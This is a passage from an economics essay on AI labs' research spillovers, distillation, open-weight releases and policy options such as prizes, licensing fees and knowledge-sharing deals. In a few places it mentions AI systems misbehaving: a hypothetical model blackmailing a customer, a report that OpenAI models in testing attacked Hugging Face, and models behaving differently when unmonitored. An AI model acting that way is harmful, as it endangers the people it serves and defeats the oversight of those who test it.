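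Neither figure measures θ, however. The period term covers everything that developers adopted at about the same time, including parallel discoveries and ideas from universities. Because each period lasts nine months to a year, this term can also make a method that took six months to reach rivals look as if everyone had it from the start. The developer term stays fixed for the whole two and a half years, so it mostly misses a secret that gives a firm a lead for a few months. The effect of such a secret may end up in the model term, along with luck and specialisation.

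Copying and independent research can produce the same lag, so the lag alone doesn't show how much a follower copied. By the gap equation, all three followers in this table are four months behind a leader that advances at a steady pace.

| Follower's own research pace, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from leaks | Time to catch up if the leader stopped | Lag one year after all leaks stopped |
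|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Never quite catches up | 16 months |
| Half | 50% | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| Nine tenths | 10% | 4.2 months | 5.2 months |

For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the important question is what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and an American part. The American part includes distillation and espionage, but also smuggled chips and training environments that Chinese labs buy. Smuggled chips give a lab compute but no knowledge, and labs pay for the training environments, so even a good estimate of the American part would overstate θ.

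Others have made claims about the size of the leaked share without measuring it. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed as a finding that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That would fit the first two rows of the table but not the third, and we can't tell from a four-month lag which row is right.

The last column suggests a test. If leaks suddenly stopped, a follower that depended on them would fall behind quickly, while one with strong research of its own would hardly be affected. American labs began something like this test in 2026 by trying to block distillation, and 祁 thinks this is forcing Chinese labs to rely more on their own data and methods. We would expect China's fall in the Artificial Analysis ranking if leaks had been important.

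But too much else changed at the same time. Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests, the United States restricted chip exports, and American labs may have sped up by using their own models for research. The effect would also be hard to see at first. Three months after a complete stop, the follower that had relied entirely on leaks would be seven months behind, and the one moving at nine tenths of the leader's pace would be 4.3 months behind. That difference is smaller than the disagreement between existing measurements of GLM-5.2.

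Better data would have to come from the labs. Cunningham and colleagues say that two of the biggest unknowns in AI progress are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs and how labs divide research spending between people and compute. These numbers would help separate a follower's own research from what it receives from others. Isolating leaks would also require records of when each lab began using a method and whether it learned of the method from a rival. No study has yet compiled such records, so the share of a typical breakthrough that leaks to rivals remains unknown.

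## Do AI firms invest too much or too little in the next breakthrough?

Business stealing leads an AI firm to invest too much in improving its model, but the firm also can't charge buyers for all the benefits they get, which leads it to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects using OpenRouter sales, so their test doesn't require knowing θ.

### Business stealing and uncollected benefits

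They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings. They matched these sales with prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, and estimated how buyers choose:

ln(model's share / share of outside options) = 2.74 × capability − 0.69 × ln(price) + other features

The outside options are free models, small models and models that couldn't be matched to test scores. At the same price, a model that is one standard deviation more capable, measured across paid models, gets about 15 times the share.

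If each developer sets the price that maximises its profit, the ratio of business stealing to uncollected benefits is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s)

where s is the developer's share of use and s₀ is the share of the outside options. A better model draws customers from everyone else, who together hold 1 − s of the market. Only those who leave profitable rivals, with 1 − s₀ − s of the market, cost another firm any profit. In spring 2026 the outside options had 19 percent, and the three main developers, treated as equals, had 27 percent each. The ratio is therefore 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. Firms invest too much only if it exceeds one.

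By these formulas, when a developer makes a small improvement, it earns an extra $1.50 and its rivals lose $0.74 for each dollar of benefit to buyers that it can't collect. Firms and buyers together gain $1.76 (1.50 − 0.74 + 1.00), which is 17 percent more than the developer gains. But developers as a group gain only $0.76, about half of what the improving firm gains. AI firms are therefore in a race in which they invest more than is best for the industry's combined profits, but still less than is best for society.

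The existence of a shortfall follows largely from the assumptions, while its size depends on the data. With this demand model and profit-maximising prices, the ratio is below one whenever the outside options have any customers. When Zhang and colleagues drop the pricing assumption and use a range of estimates for profit margins and price sensitivity, the ratio falls between 0.15 and 0.89. Their estimates of price sensitivity run from 0.69 to about 2, and they had no clean experiment to narrow the range. The estimate of 0.69 can't be right if firms maximise profit, because a developer facing it would earn more by raising its price.

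Rapid turnover of models isn't evidence of overinvestment either. A frontier model loses half its share in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, partly because programmers care more about capability. But buyers who care more about capability also gain more from an improvement, so this sensitivity cancels out of the ratio.

### What leaks do to the comparison

So far, each developer improves only through its own spending. We can now add leaks between developers to the small model. With three equal developers, each improvement takes $0.37 from each of the two rivals, so b is 0.37. The developer also gains $0.76 from new use and from customers who leave the outside options, so v is 0.76. The threshold b/(b + v) is about 0.33.

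| θ | Gain to the firm ($) | Gain to the three developers ($) | Gain to developers and buyers ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.06 | 2.46 |
| 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 5.28 |

If each rival gets more than a third of an advance for free (θ > 1/3), the race becomes a public-goods problem. Investment is below the social optimum at every θ, and the shortfall grows quickly as θ rises. At θ = 0.33, an improvement is worth 2.3 times as much to developers and buyers together as to the firm that pays for it.

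If an advance's value halves every twelve weeks, as a model's revenue share does, a θ of 0.33 corresponds to rivals getting the whole advance about 19 weeks late. If the value halves once a year, the same θ corresponds to a delay of about 19 months. Firms could therefore be racing to release the next model while free riding on each other's longer-lasting advances. Open-weight followers trail by roughly 19 weeks, but they catch up that quickly partly through their own research, so their θ is probably lower than the lag suggests.

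Better open-weight models also lower the ratio. By spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model had shrunk from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this change alone would raise the outside options' share from 19 to 39 percent and lower the ratio to 0.51. The planner would then value an improvement about 34 percent more than the developer does, and the threshold θ would fall to about 0.21.

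In the actual market, the outside options' share instead fell from 27 percent before May 2025 to 15 percent afterward, which raised the ratio from 0.64 to 0.79. Coding agents became the dominant users in that period, and their developers concentrated their use on a few frontier models. Free alternatives improved, but for the most valuable work, buyers cared more about the remaining gap between those alternatives and the frontier models.

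### The harms this leaves out

The planner in this calculation counts firms' profits, buyers' gains and the cost of compute, but not accidents, misuse such as hacking, lost jobs or the risk of catastrophe. With no leaks, the case for more investment disappears if an improvement causes more than $0.26 of harm for each $1.50 its developer earns.

Suppose a better model adds $300 million to its developer's profit. The developer's investment would then be excessive if the expected harm were about $52 million. A one in 100,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster is nearly that much, at $50 million. At θ = 0.33, the expected harm would have to be about $400 million because more firms and buyers benefit, but leaks may also put a dangerous capability in more hands. We can therefore conclude from the sales data only that business stealing by itself is a weak reason to want slower AI research, and not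 whether society would want it faster.

### Research in other industries

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the same two forces across American companies. They treated two firms as close in technology if they patented in similar fields, and close in the product market if they sold in the same industries. A company should benefit when firms with similar technology do more research, but lose when firms with similar products do. To identify cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

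One study of R&D by firms found that spillovers outweighed business stealing and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended that study's data from 2001 to 2015 and its sample from 705 firms to 1,985. They estimated a social return of 58 percent and a private return of 14 percent, compared with 55 and 21 percent in the earlier study.

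In their formula, an extra dollar of accumulated research raises the firm's own yearly output by about 3.5 cents through higher productivity, wins it another 10 cents' worth of business from rivals, and raises other firms' output by 54 cents. Nearly three quarters of the private return is therefore business stealing. Firms still do too little research, because the spillovers to other firms are much larger than the business stealing.

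AI may differ from the average industry in this sample, where many firms that share a technology sell different products. A leak from one of those firms can help another without strengthening a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use similar methods to sell similar products, so a leak between them makes competition tougher. Buyers then get more of the gain, leaving less for the firm that did the research.

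The method also relies on patents, but AI labs keep much of their work secret. It does not account for shared danger, which is small for most products.

Estimates based on share prices can also mislead during a boom. Between 1995 and 2004, the apparent effect of spillovers on firms' market value was 48 percent larger than in the late 1980s, and the apparent effect of business stealing was 38 percent smaller. Lucking and colleagues attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy firms around the dot-com boom. Estimates based on AI companies' share prices today could likewise overstate spillovers.

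They also found signs that firms react to each other. In 2010–2015, when a firm's product-market rivals had accumulated 10 percent more research, the firm tended to spend about 0.8 percent more on research relative to its sales. There was no clear link before 1995. The later link is small, and a promising new technology could raise every firm's spending without any firm reacting to another.

### How AI firms behave

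Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, which Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Together with Oracle, they have committed more than $3 trillion for coming years, including leases, buildings and energy, according to الاقتصادية's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

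Most of this money buys data centres, which also serve customers. Research spending is harder to see. Zhang and colleagues use estimates that OpenAI used about $8.3 billion of compute for research in 2025, double the previous year's figure, and Anthropic about $4.1 billion, nearly triple. After paying for the compute that runs their models, OpenAI had about $3.5 billion of revenue left and Anthropic about $1.5 billion, less than half the cost of each firm's research compute.

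Heavy spending doesn't prove that firms are racing. If a breakthrough is valuable enough, even firms that free ride will spend billions on it, though spending more would raise their joint profit. The growth in research compute is evidence against an industry-wide waiting game, in which firms hold back and let others pay. But firms may still be holding back on particular projects, such as an expensive new approach that everyone could copy if it worked.

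The timing of releases looks more like a race. Anthropic, which had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, released eight frontier models in roughly that period. The typical one came a week after a rival's frontier release. If the 22 frontier releases by other developers had been spread at random, the typical gap would have been nearly four weeks. Labs may keep finished models ready to release soon after a rival does, although eight releases are a small sample.

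The demand estimates suggest why labs would do this. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of two equal rivals raises its share from 27 to 46 percent, while one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14 percent. In the release game by Zhang and colleagues, firms therefore take turns leading and never release in the same month. When releases are cheap, each firm follows its rival's release within one or two months, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. The game explains when labs release models better than how much research they do, because its firms get the frontier without paying for research.

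Other firms can follow a breakthrough at low cost. Cursor, for example, built its coding model on Moonshot's instead of paying for the original training. But followers often earn little on each sale. The price charged by the cheapest outside host of an open-weight model gives a rough estimate of what the model costs to run. By that estimate, DeepSeek's gross margin is about 10 percent and Moonshot's about 19 percent, though Alibaba's is 83 percent. A model 0.39 standard deviations behind the frontier also gets only about a third of the leader's share at the same price. Followers save money on research but give up much of the revenue, so some firms can still race to lead while others free ride on their work.

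### Why spend so much if knowledge spreads so fast?

Even a short lead may be profitable. A frontier model earns roughly half to two thirds of its lifetime revenue in the first four months after its launch period, depending on how fast the market grows, so a follower that arrives later misses most of the best sales.

To test whether this is enough, Zhang and colleagues calculate what a model must earn to repay its training. If 60 percent of revenue remains after running costs and the market grows about as fast as the leading labs' sales, the model's annualized revenue a month after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times the cost of training, or about $1.3–1.6 billion for a $500 million training run. Among ten closed models with rough cost estimates, the median earned 2.6 times the cost of its final training run.

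Short leads can therefore pay for training runs, but not for the research behind them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute as on the final runs of that year's models. At the median return, sales of those models would cover only about a quarter of the cost of that research compute. The rest has to come from later models that use the same research, so it matters that a developer loses its overall lead more slowly.

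Compute is another explanation, and it fits the largest spending figures better, since a data centre can't leak to rivals as a training method can. Leaks may even make chips more valuable, because a firm with ten times as many chips can apply a leaked method at ten times the scale. A cloud company also profits when any lab that rents its chips makes a breakthrough. Amazon plans to spend the most of the four, $220 billion this year, although the three labs at the top of the Artificial Analysis index are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In October Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth as demand for AI surged (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Much of the $720 billion is therefore compatible with breakthroughs spreading quickly between firms. But this doesn't explain why labs devote so much of their compute to research instead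 of selling it to customers.

The need to do research in order to absorb other firms' results may explain part of that, especially for followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. It explains less about the leaders, which have less to learn from others. The leaders also fund work on unproven ideas, which a firm that only wanted to keep up could leave to its rivals.

Labs may also believe that the race ends in a decisive prize. With Gan's numbers, a one-month lead at the finish raises a lab's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33.3 to 35.0 percent. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, that month is worth $17 billion. If the lab sees only a 10 percent chance that such a prize exists, the month is still worth $1.7 billion, more than twice what OpenAI spent on research compute in an average month of 2025.

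Diffusion weakens this argument when the prize is far off. At Gan's leak rate of 10.6 percent a month, a lead gained two years before the prize is won would shrink to about 8 percent of its original size, and the $1.7 billion would fall to about $140 million. Belief in a final prize therefore explains heavy research spending only if labs think the prize is near, or that a lead will speed up their own research enough to offset the leaks. If they think it is far off, they have more reason to buy chips and data centres, which they would still own when the prize is won.

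These explanations are hard to separate because they predict similar behaviour. A lab that expected ordinary profits from a fast-growing market would also spend more than it earned today. A better test would be whether a lab keeps its best model for internal research, which makes sense mainly if it expects a large reward for being ahead later. Labs do hold models back, but safety testing and a shortage of chips can also delay a release.

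### Could the spenders be wrong?

Some doubt that labs will capture much of the value they create. Silicon Continent expects competition to pass most of it to users, and the price data support this. On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71 percent a year, mainly because new models offer more capability per dollar. The prices of older models rarely fall, and these models lose customers instead.

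Market growth has offset much of this loss. The median frontier model that was still on sale after a year had lost over 90 percent of its revenue share, but its revenue in dollars was only 8 percent lower because total spending on OpenRouter had grown twelvefold. If the market stopped growing, a new model would need yearly revenue of 4.2 times its training cost to recover that cost, instead of about three times. Labs that had planned for continued growth could then have spent too much, even if knowledge kept spreading at the same speed.

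Even if the sceptics are right about profits, the spending may not be wasteful for society. A lab that loses $1 billion on a model worth $3 billion more to users than they pay for it has made a bad investment, but users gain more than the lab loses. Labs that overestimate their future profits may partly offset the underinvestment that diffusion causes. This only helps if the research does more good than harm, and it lasts only as long as investors keep funding it.

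Grace questions the value of speed itself, because labs may be mistaken about the prize for being first. In Gan's baseline, a racing lab accepts an expected loss of about 2.75 percent of everything it has at stake to arrive one month sooner, because it expects to gain as much. If being first brings no prize, arriving a month sooner is worth only 0.25 percent. The lab then loses 11 times as much from the last month of haste as it gains, even counting only its own gains and losses.

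## Who controls how much spreads, and what should policy do about it?

Labs partly control how much of their breakthroughs spreads. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, while DeepSeek published its training method and released R1's weights. Governments can also raise or lower the amount of spread, θ, through laws on patents, hiring, exports and disclosure, although the small model treats it as fixed.

### Why would a firm give its work away?

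In the small model, no firm would choose to let its breakthroughs spread, because a firm gains most from its own breakthrough when nothing spreads. Real firms release AI models because doing so has benefits that this calculation leaves out, and because a firm that is behind has less to lose.

Suppose a leader's model is worth $12 a day to a customer, a follower's is worth $8, and both cost nothing to run. The leader can charge $4 a day, the difference in value, and the follower can't win customers even by charging almost nothing. The follower therefore loses no profit by releasing its weights, while the leader would lose $4 a day per customer by releasing its own. Real followers do make some sales, because customers have different needs, but they still give up less than the leader would.

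*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that can choose any degree of openness. A closed developer pays for hosting but gets a share of the revenue that other firms earn by adapting its model. Opening the model means giving up that revenue, but it improves the developer's reputation and leaves hosting to users. Developers with strong models mostly stay closed, while those with weak models often open them partly so that other firms can improve them enough to make them worth using. Google roughly follows this pattern, selling its best models and giving away less capable ones.

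Some firms profit from what they sell alongside a free model. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia sells more chips when more developers can run models, and that it plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years. Microsoft rents out computing power, and open models make it less dependent on OpenAI. Meta could use free models to undercut its rivals' subscriptions. Azoulay and colleagues thought a "rogue" technology giant with such motives might be the best hope for open AI, though they doubted Meta's commitment would last. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights.

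*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) suggests that open models may also be a way for Chinese firms to compete under trade restrictions. A foreign customer that wouldn't send its data to a Chinese company's servers can run the company's model on its own servers.

Licensing lies between keeping a model secret and giving it away. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer can then spread its model widely among small users and still charge the firms that gain most from it. Licensing a training method is harder because, as Arrow described, a buyer can't judge a secret's value without learning it.

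*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines how a developer sets its fee and its openness together. A customer firm adapts the developer's model for its own product, and later a competing model appears. The more the customer has learned about the first model, the less it wants to switch. If the customer learns little, it will leave anyway, so the developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but withholds information that would make switching easier. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers the fee to encourage use and can be more open again.

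A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire. A developer that was charging a low fee to keep its customer may no longer be able to keep that customer, so the developer charges more while it can. The customer may then do less with the model than before, even though the model is more open.

### Should ideas spread at a price?

Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, model an industry in which some firms pay to invent a product and others copy it. If k of N potential producers have the idea, their number grows at the rate

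dk/dt = γk(N − k)

where γ measures how easily ideas spread. Growth is slow at first, because there are few firms to copy, and slow again at the end, because few firms are left to learn. The price falls as more firms produce, so an innovator depends on what it earns early on.

If copying is free, too few firms innovate, since none of them earns anything from what imitators learn. If each imitator had to hand over a share α of its profits and α were 1, too many firms would innovate. They would compete for fees from a limited number of imitators, and an extra innovator would mostly take licensees from the others, which is business stealing in the market for ideas. The best α is always between 0 and 1.

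Jovanovic and Wang fit the model to the early American car and personal computer industries, where firms copied each other more or less freely. The best fee would have been 6.9 percent of imitators' profits for cars and 5.6 percent for computers if imitators couldn't resell the idea, and 16.6 and 13.3 percent if they could. All four are well below the 25 percent customary in licensing deals. The best fee would have raised welfare by 13 percent in cars and 26 percent in computers.

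A government that can't make imitators pay might instead try to slow them down to give innovators a longer lead. In Jovanovic and Wang's model, this attracts more innovators but lowers welfare in all 18 industries they studied. Car-making spread faster in Michigan than elsewhere, partly because the state didn't let employers stop workers from joining competitors. The model implies that if the whole country had matched Michigan's rate, there would have been about 40 percent fewer original innovators, but welfare would have been 3.1 percent higher because imitators would have expanded production sooner.

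In these terms, a ban on distillation lowers γ, while a fee for training on another lab's outputs raises α. Under the model, the fee is the better policy. But the model covers only one invention, so it leaves out the next breakthrough that a longer lead might help fund. It also assumes many small producers and no shared hazard. It is therefore a better guide to how widely firms should use an existing method than to whether a few large labs will fund the next one.

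### Why does the same policy help in one case and harm in another?

The small model shows how much the right policy depends on θ. We again take three labs with v = 10, b = 15 and c = 100. At θ = 0.2 they race, and at θ = 0.9 they free ride. The joint value in this table is the expected profit per lab, minus the prizes the government pays, plus the tax it collects.

| Policy | Research per lab, θ = 0.2 | Joint value per lab, θ = 0.2 | Research per lab, θ = 0.9 | Joint value per lab, θ = 0.9 |
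|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | −1.0 | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| Prize of 15 per breakthrough | 0.49 | −5.1 | 0.28 | 3.9 |
| Shared facilities that halve research costs | 0.68 | −2.0 | 0.26 | 5.6 |
| Compulsory publication (θ becomes 1) | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Tax of 20 per breakthrough | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A prize of 15 brings research to exactly the level the labs would choose jointly when θ = 0.9, but makes their losses five times as large when θ = 0.2. Shared facilities also hurt racing labs. They halve the cost of each experiment, but each lab then does twice as much research, so its losses double.

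Compulsory publication has the opposite pattern. It ends the race at θ = 0.2, much as full publication does in Gan's model. At θ = 0.9 it removes the small competitive reward that labs still had, so they do even less research.

If labs do joint research and also agree on how much to do, they gain whether competition is a race or a public-goods problem, though users may lose if the labs agree to do less.

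Requiring labs to publish everything and paying them a prize for each breakthrough can work without anyone knowing θ. With a prize of 20, each lab chooses 0.30 and the joint value is 4.5, whether θ was initially 0.2 or 0.9. The prize equals what the two rivals gain from the published result. The government would still have to estimate that gain and make sure labs withheld nothing, which is difficult when much of the knowledge is unwritten.

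The best prize is smaller when breakthroughs create a shared hazard. If each breakthrough adds 4 to every lab's expected disaster losses, labs at θ = 0.9 still do too little research for their joint benefit. But the prize of 15 now leaves them slightly worse off than no prize, and the best prize is 7. If breakthroughs also endanger people outside the industry, the best policy is an even smaller prize or a tax.

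The table also leaves out buyers' gains. Once we count them, the estimates from OpenRouter sales imply that even racing labs do too little research. So unless the research is dangerous, a prize could benefit society even when it makes the labs' race worse.

### Can a leader trade knowledge for restraint?

A leader can also trade its knowledge for something else it wants. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states competing to develop "transformative AI", which gives a lasting advantage to whichever develops it first. In the model, research also yields smaller, immediately useful discoveries along the way and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

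The leader can offer the laggard a deal. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between the two stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. If either breaks the deal, they go back to competing.

The laggard accepts the deal only if it is far enough behind that it probably wouldn't win a race. The leader offers it only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In one example, both prefer the deal when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. Higher stakes can make an agreement easier because they give the leader more to fear from a race. In this example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the leader wouldn't share at any gap.

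The gap doesn't always have to be intermediate. If the smaller discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard drops out without any payment. If accidents are harmful enough, a leader may keep sharing however far ahead it is, to prevent the laggard's accidents. If the smaller discoveries are very valuable, no gap works.

A leader that wants a laggard to stop racing can do better by sharing knowledge than by paying cash. A laggard that takes cash and stops its research falls further behind, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this won't accept the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

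Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase. The treaty also illustrates the danger of offering knowledge as an incentive. Some studies they cite find that states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

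For AI, diffusion makes such a deal harder to reach. A leader can bargain only with knowledge it can withhold, and a follower that will get most of that knowledge within months anyway has little reason to give up research in exchange. Tighter secrecy could therefore make a later sharing agreement more likely. The follower must also keep doing enough research to use what it receives. Stafford and Trager suggest letting it work in related areas that don't bring it too close to the forbidden technology.

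The leader may not be able to see whether the follower is keeping its promise. According to one analysis, the deal can survive even if the follower could do research in secret, for example when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents are very costly. It is less clear how two real competitors would agree on the size of the gap between them, since estimates of how far GLM-5.2 was behind ranged from two to seven months.

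### Why might labs share safety findings but not capabilities?

One lab's safety failure can hurt every lab. If a model blackmails a customer, the customer may lose trust in AI altogether, and a catastrophe could hurt all the labs much more. Each lab therefore has a reason to help its rivals avoid safety failures. That reason doesn't apply to capabilities, because when one lab's model can't do a task, the customer can try another lab's model.

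Suppose three labs each make one breakthrough, and each breakthrough adds 4 to every lab's expected losses from disasters. One lab then finds a way to halve the danger. If it keeps the method to itself, only its own breakthrough becomes safer, and its expected losses fall by 2. If it gives the method to the others, all three breakthroughs become safer, and its expected losses fall by 6. It would share the method freely, unless rivals gained customers by appearing safer.

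The three labs together save 18, but the lab that found the method gets only a third of that benefit. Labs may therefore be willing to share safety research and still do too little of it. A prize or subsidy for safety research is less likely to feed a race than one for capabilities.

But the two kinds of research overlap. A lab that teaches its model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones has made it safer and more useful. Customers notice the difference, so the lab may prefer to keep the method secret.

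*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model to show why this overlap matters. Labs that pool computing power, data and designs reach dangerous systems sooner, so untaxed cooperation increases the expected harm. Kapelko proposes a regulator that arranges such deals, charges labs for that expected harm and spends the money on safety research. If a deal brought deployment forward by six months, and safety research during those months would have cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the fee would be $10 billion.

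If too much of the fee-funded research also improves capabilities, the scheme makes the race worse, and arranging more deals doesn't help. Even purely protective research can lose part of its effect, because the labs in Gan's model speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A government that funds safety work would do well to choose projects that do little to improve capabilities, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it isn't being monitored.

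### Should governments restrict distillation?

In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*) noted in mid-October that the government hadn't put any open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the subject. A week later, Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) reported on a bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter distillation.

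One of the bill's sponsors told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation encourages stealing over innovation. This is the free-riding argument, and its strength depends on how much leaks reduce research. Anthropic wants to go further, and in July it called for tighter export controls to extend the American lead (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

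Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that restrictions would give American labs more time to make their models safe. If Chinese labs depend heavily on leaks, the restrictions could let American labs slow down without losing their lead. But American labs also compete with each other, and blocking Chinese labs wouldn't change that. If the restrictions also reduced leaks between American labs, those labs would probably speed up. In the small model, lowering θ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises each lab's research from 0.16 to 0.25. To gain time for safety, the American labs would also have to agree to slow down.

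Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants to punish labs for large-scale fraud, such as using fake accounts, but not for distillation itself. Any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so he thinks nobody could enforce a ban on distillation. Even an enforceable ban, he argues, would protect two or three frontier labs from competition with every other developer. He expects stopping the fraud to slow Chinese progress but not end it.

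Fraud is a sensible legal line, but it doesn't separate harmful diffusion from useful diffusion, because a rival learns the same things from a million answers whether it bought them honestly or through fake accounts. The law can protect a lab's right to refuse a sale or charge more, which is closer to Jovanovic and Wang's licence fee than to a ban. But a leading lab may not want to license its outputs to a close competitor at any realistic price. Labs are also acting on their own. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from altering a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

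### Do open-weight models spread danger or power?

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It draws on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The chairmen found that companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.

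The chairmen compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. American carriers kept buying the equipment after Congress warned in 2012 of a security threat, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They expect Chinese AI to be harder to remove, because developers can adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from. They also argue that state money lets Chinese labs sell at a loss until customers depend on them.

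The comparison fits some risks better than others. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer raises prices or China blocks exports, though it may not get later versions. But the company can't easily find hidden flaws in the model by testing it.

Hacking is the chairmen's most urgent concern. They cite an American lab's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided five months earlier was too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Z.ai's model and remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

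Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, evaluating them systematically, and building American open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would similarly promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. American open models would give American companies an alternative, but Chinese labs could download them too. More capable models would therefore do more to undermine the chairmen's other goal of stopping Chinese labs from copying American capabilities.

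Supporters of open models worry more about a few companies controlling AI. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others argued in an open letter that open weights strengthen competition, lower costs and keep customers from depending on one supplier, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They added that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. They also admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a model after releasing it.

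Anthropic gives more weight to that risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update released weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia replied that misuse isn't unique to open systems. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face that month were closed and still in testing, though Axios treats the attack as a test of Amodei's argument. The attack is evidence that such capabilities are dangerous and that closed developers can lose control of them too.

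Both sides have commercial interests. Open models help Nvidia sell chips, while closed models are Anthropic's main product. 吕 said OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the first list of 25 signatories because they plan to go public on the strength of closed models. But Xinhua's list of 32, published later that day, included OpenAI.

Whether to release a model depends largely on how dangerous it is. Releasing a weaker model adds little danger if criminals can already get something similar, and it limits what leading labs can charge. But a release can't be undone, so if a model has a new ability to attack computer networks, a developer or regulator has reason to test it first and give defenders time to prepare.

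Open weights may also reduce concentration less than their supporters hope, since a firm still needs computing power, private data and access to customers. Azoulay and colleagues recommend policies that break up control of these assets or let more firms share them. But cheaper access to computing, like shared research facilities, also lets more labs join a race, so both help most when labs are doing too little research.
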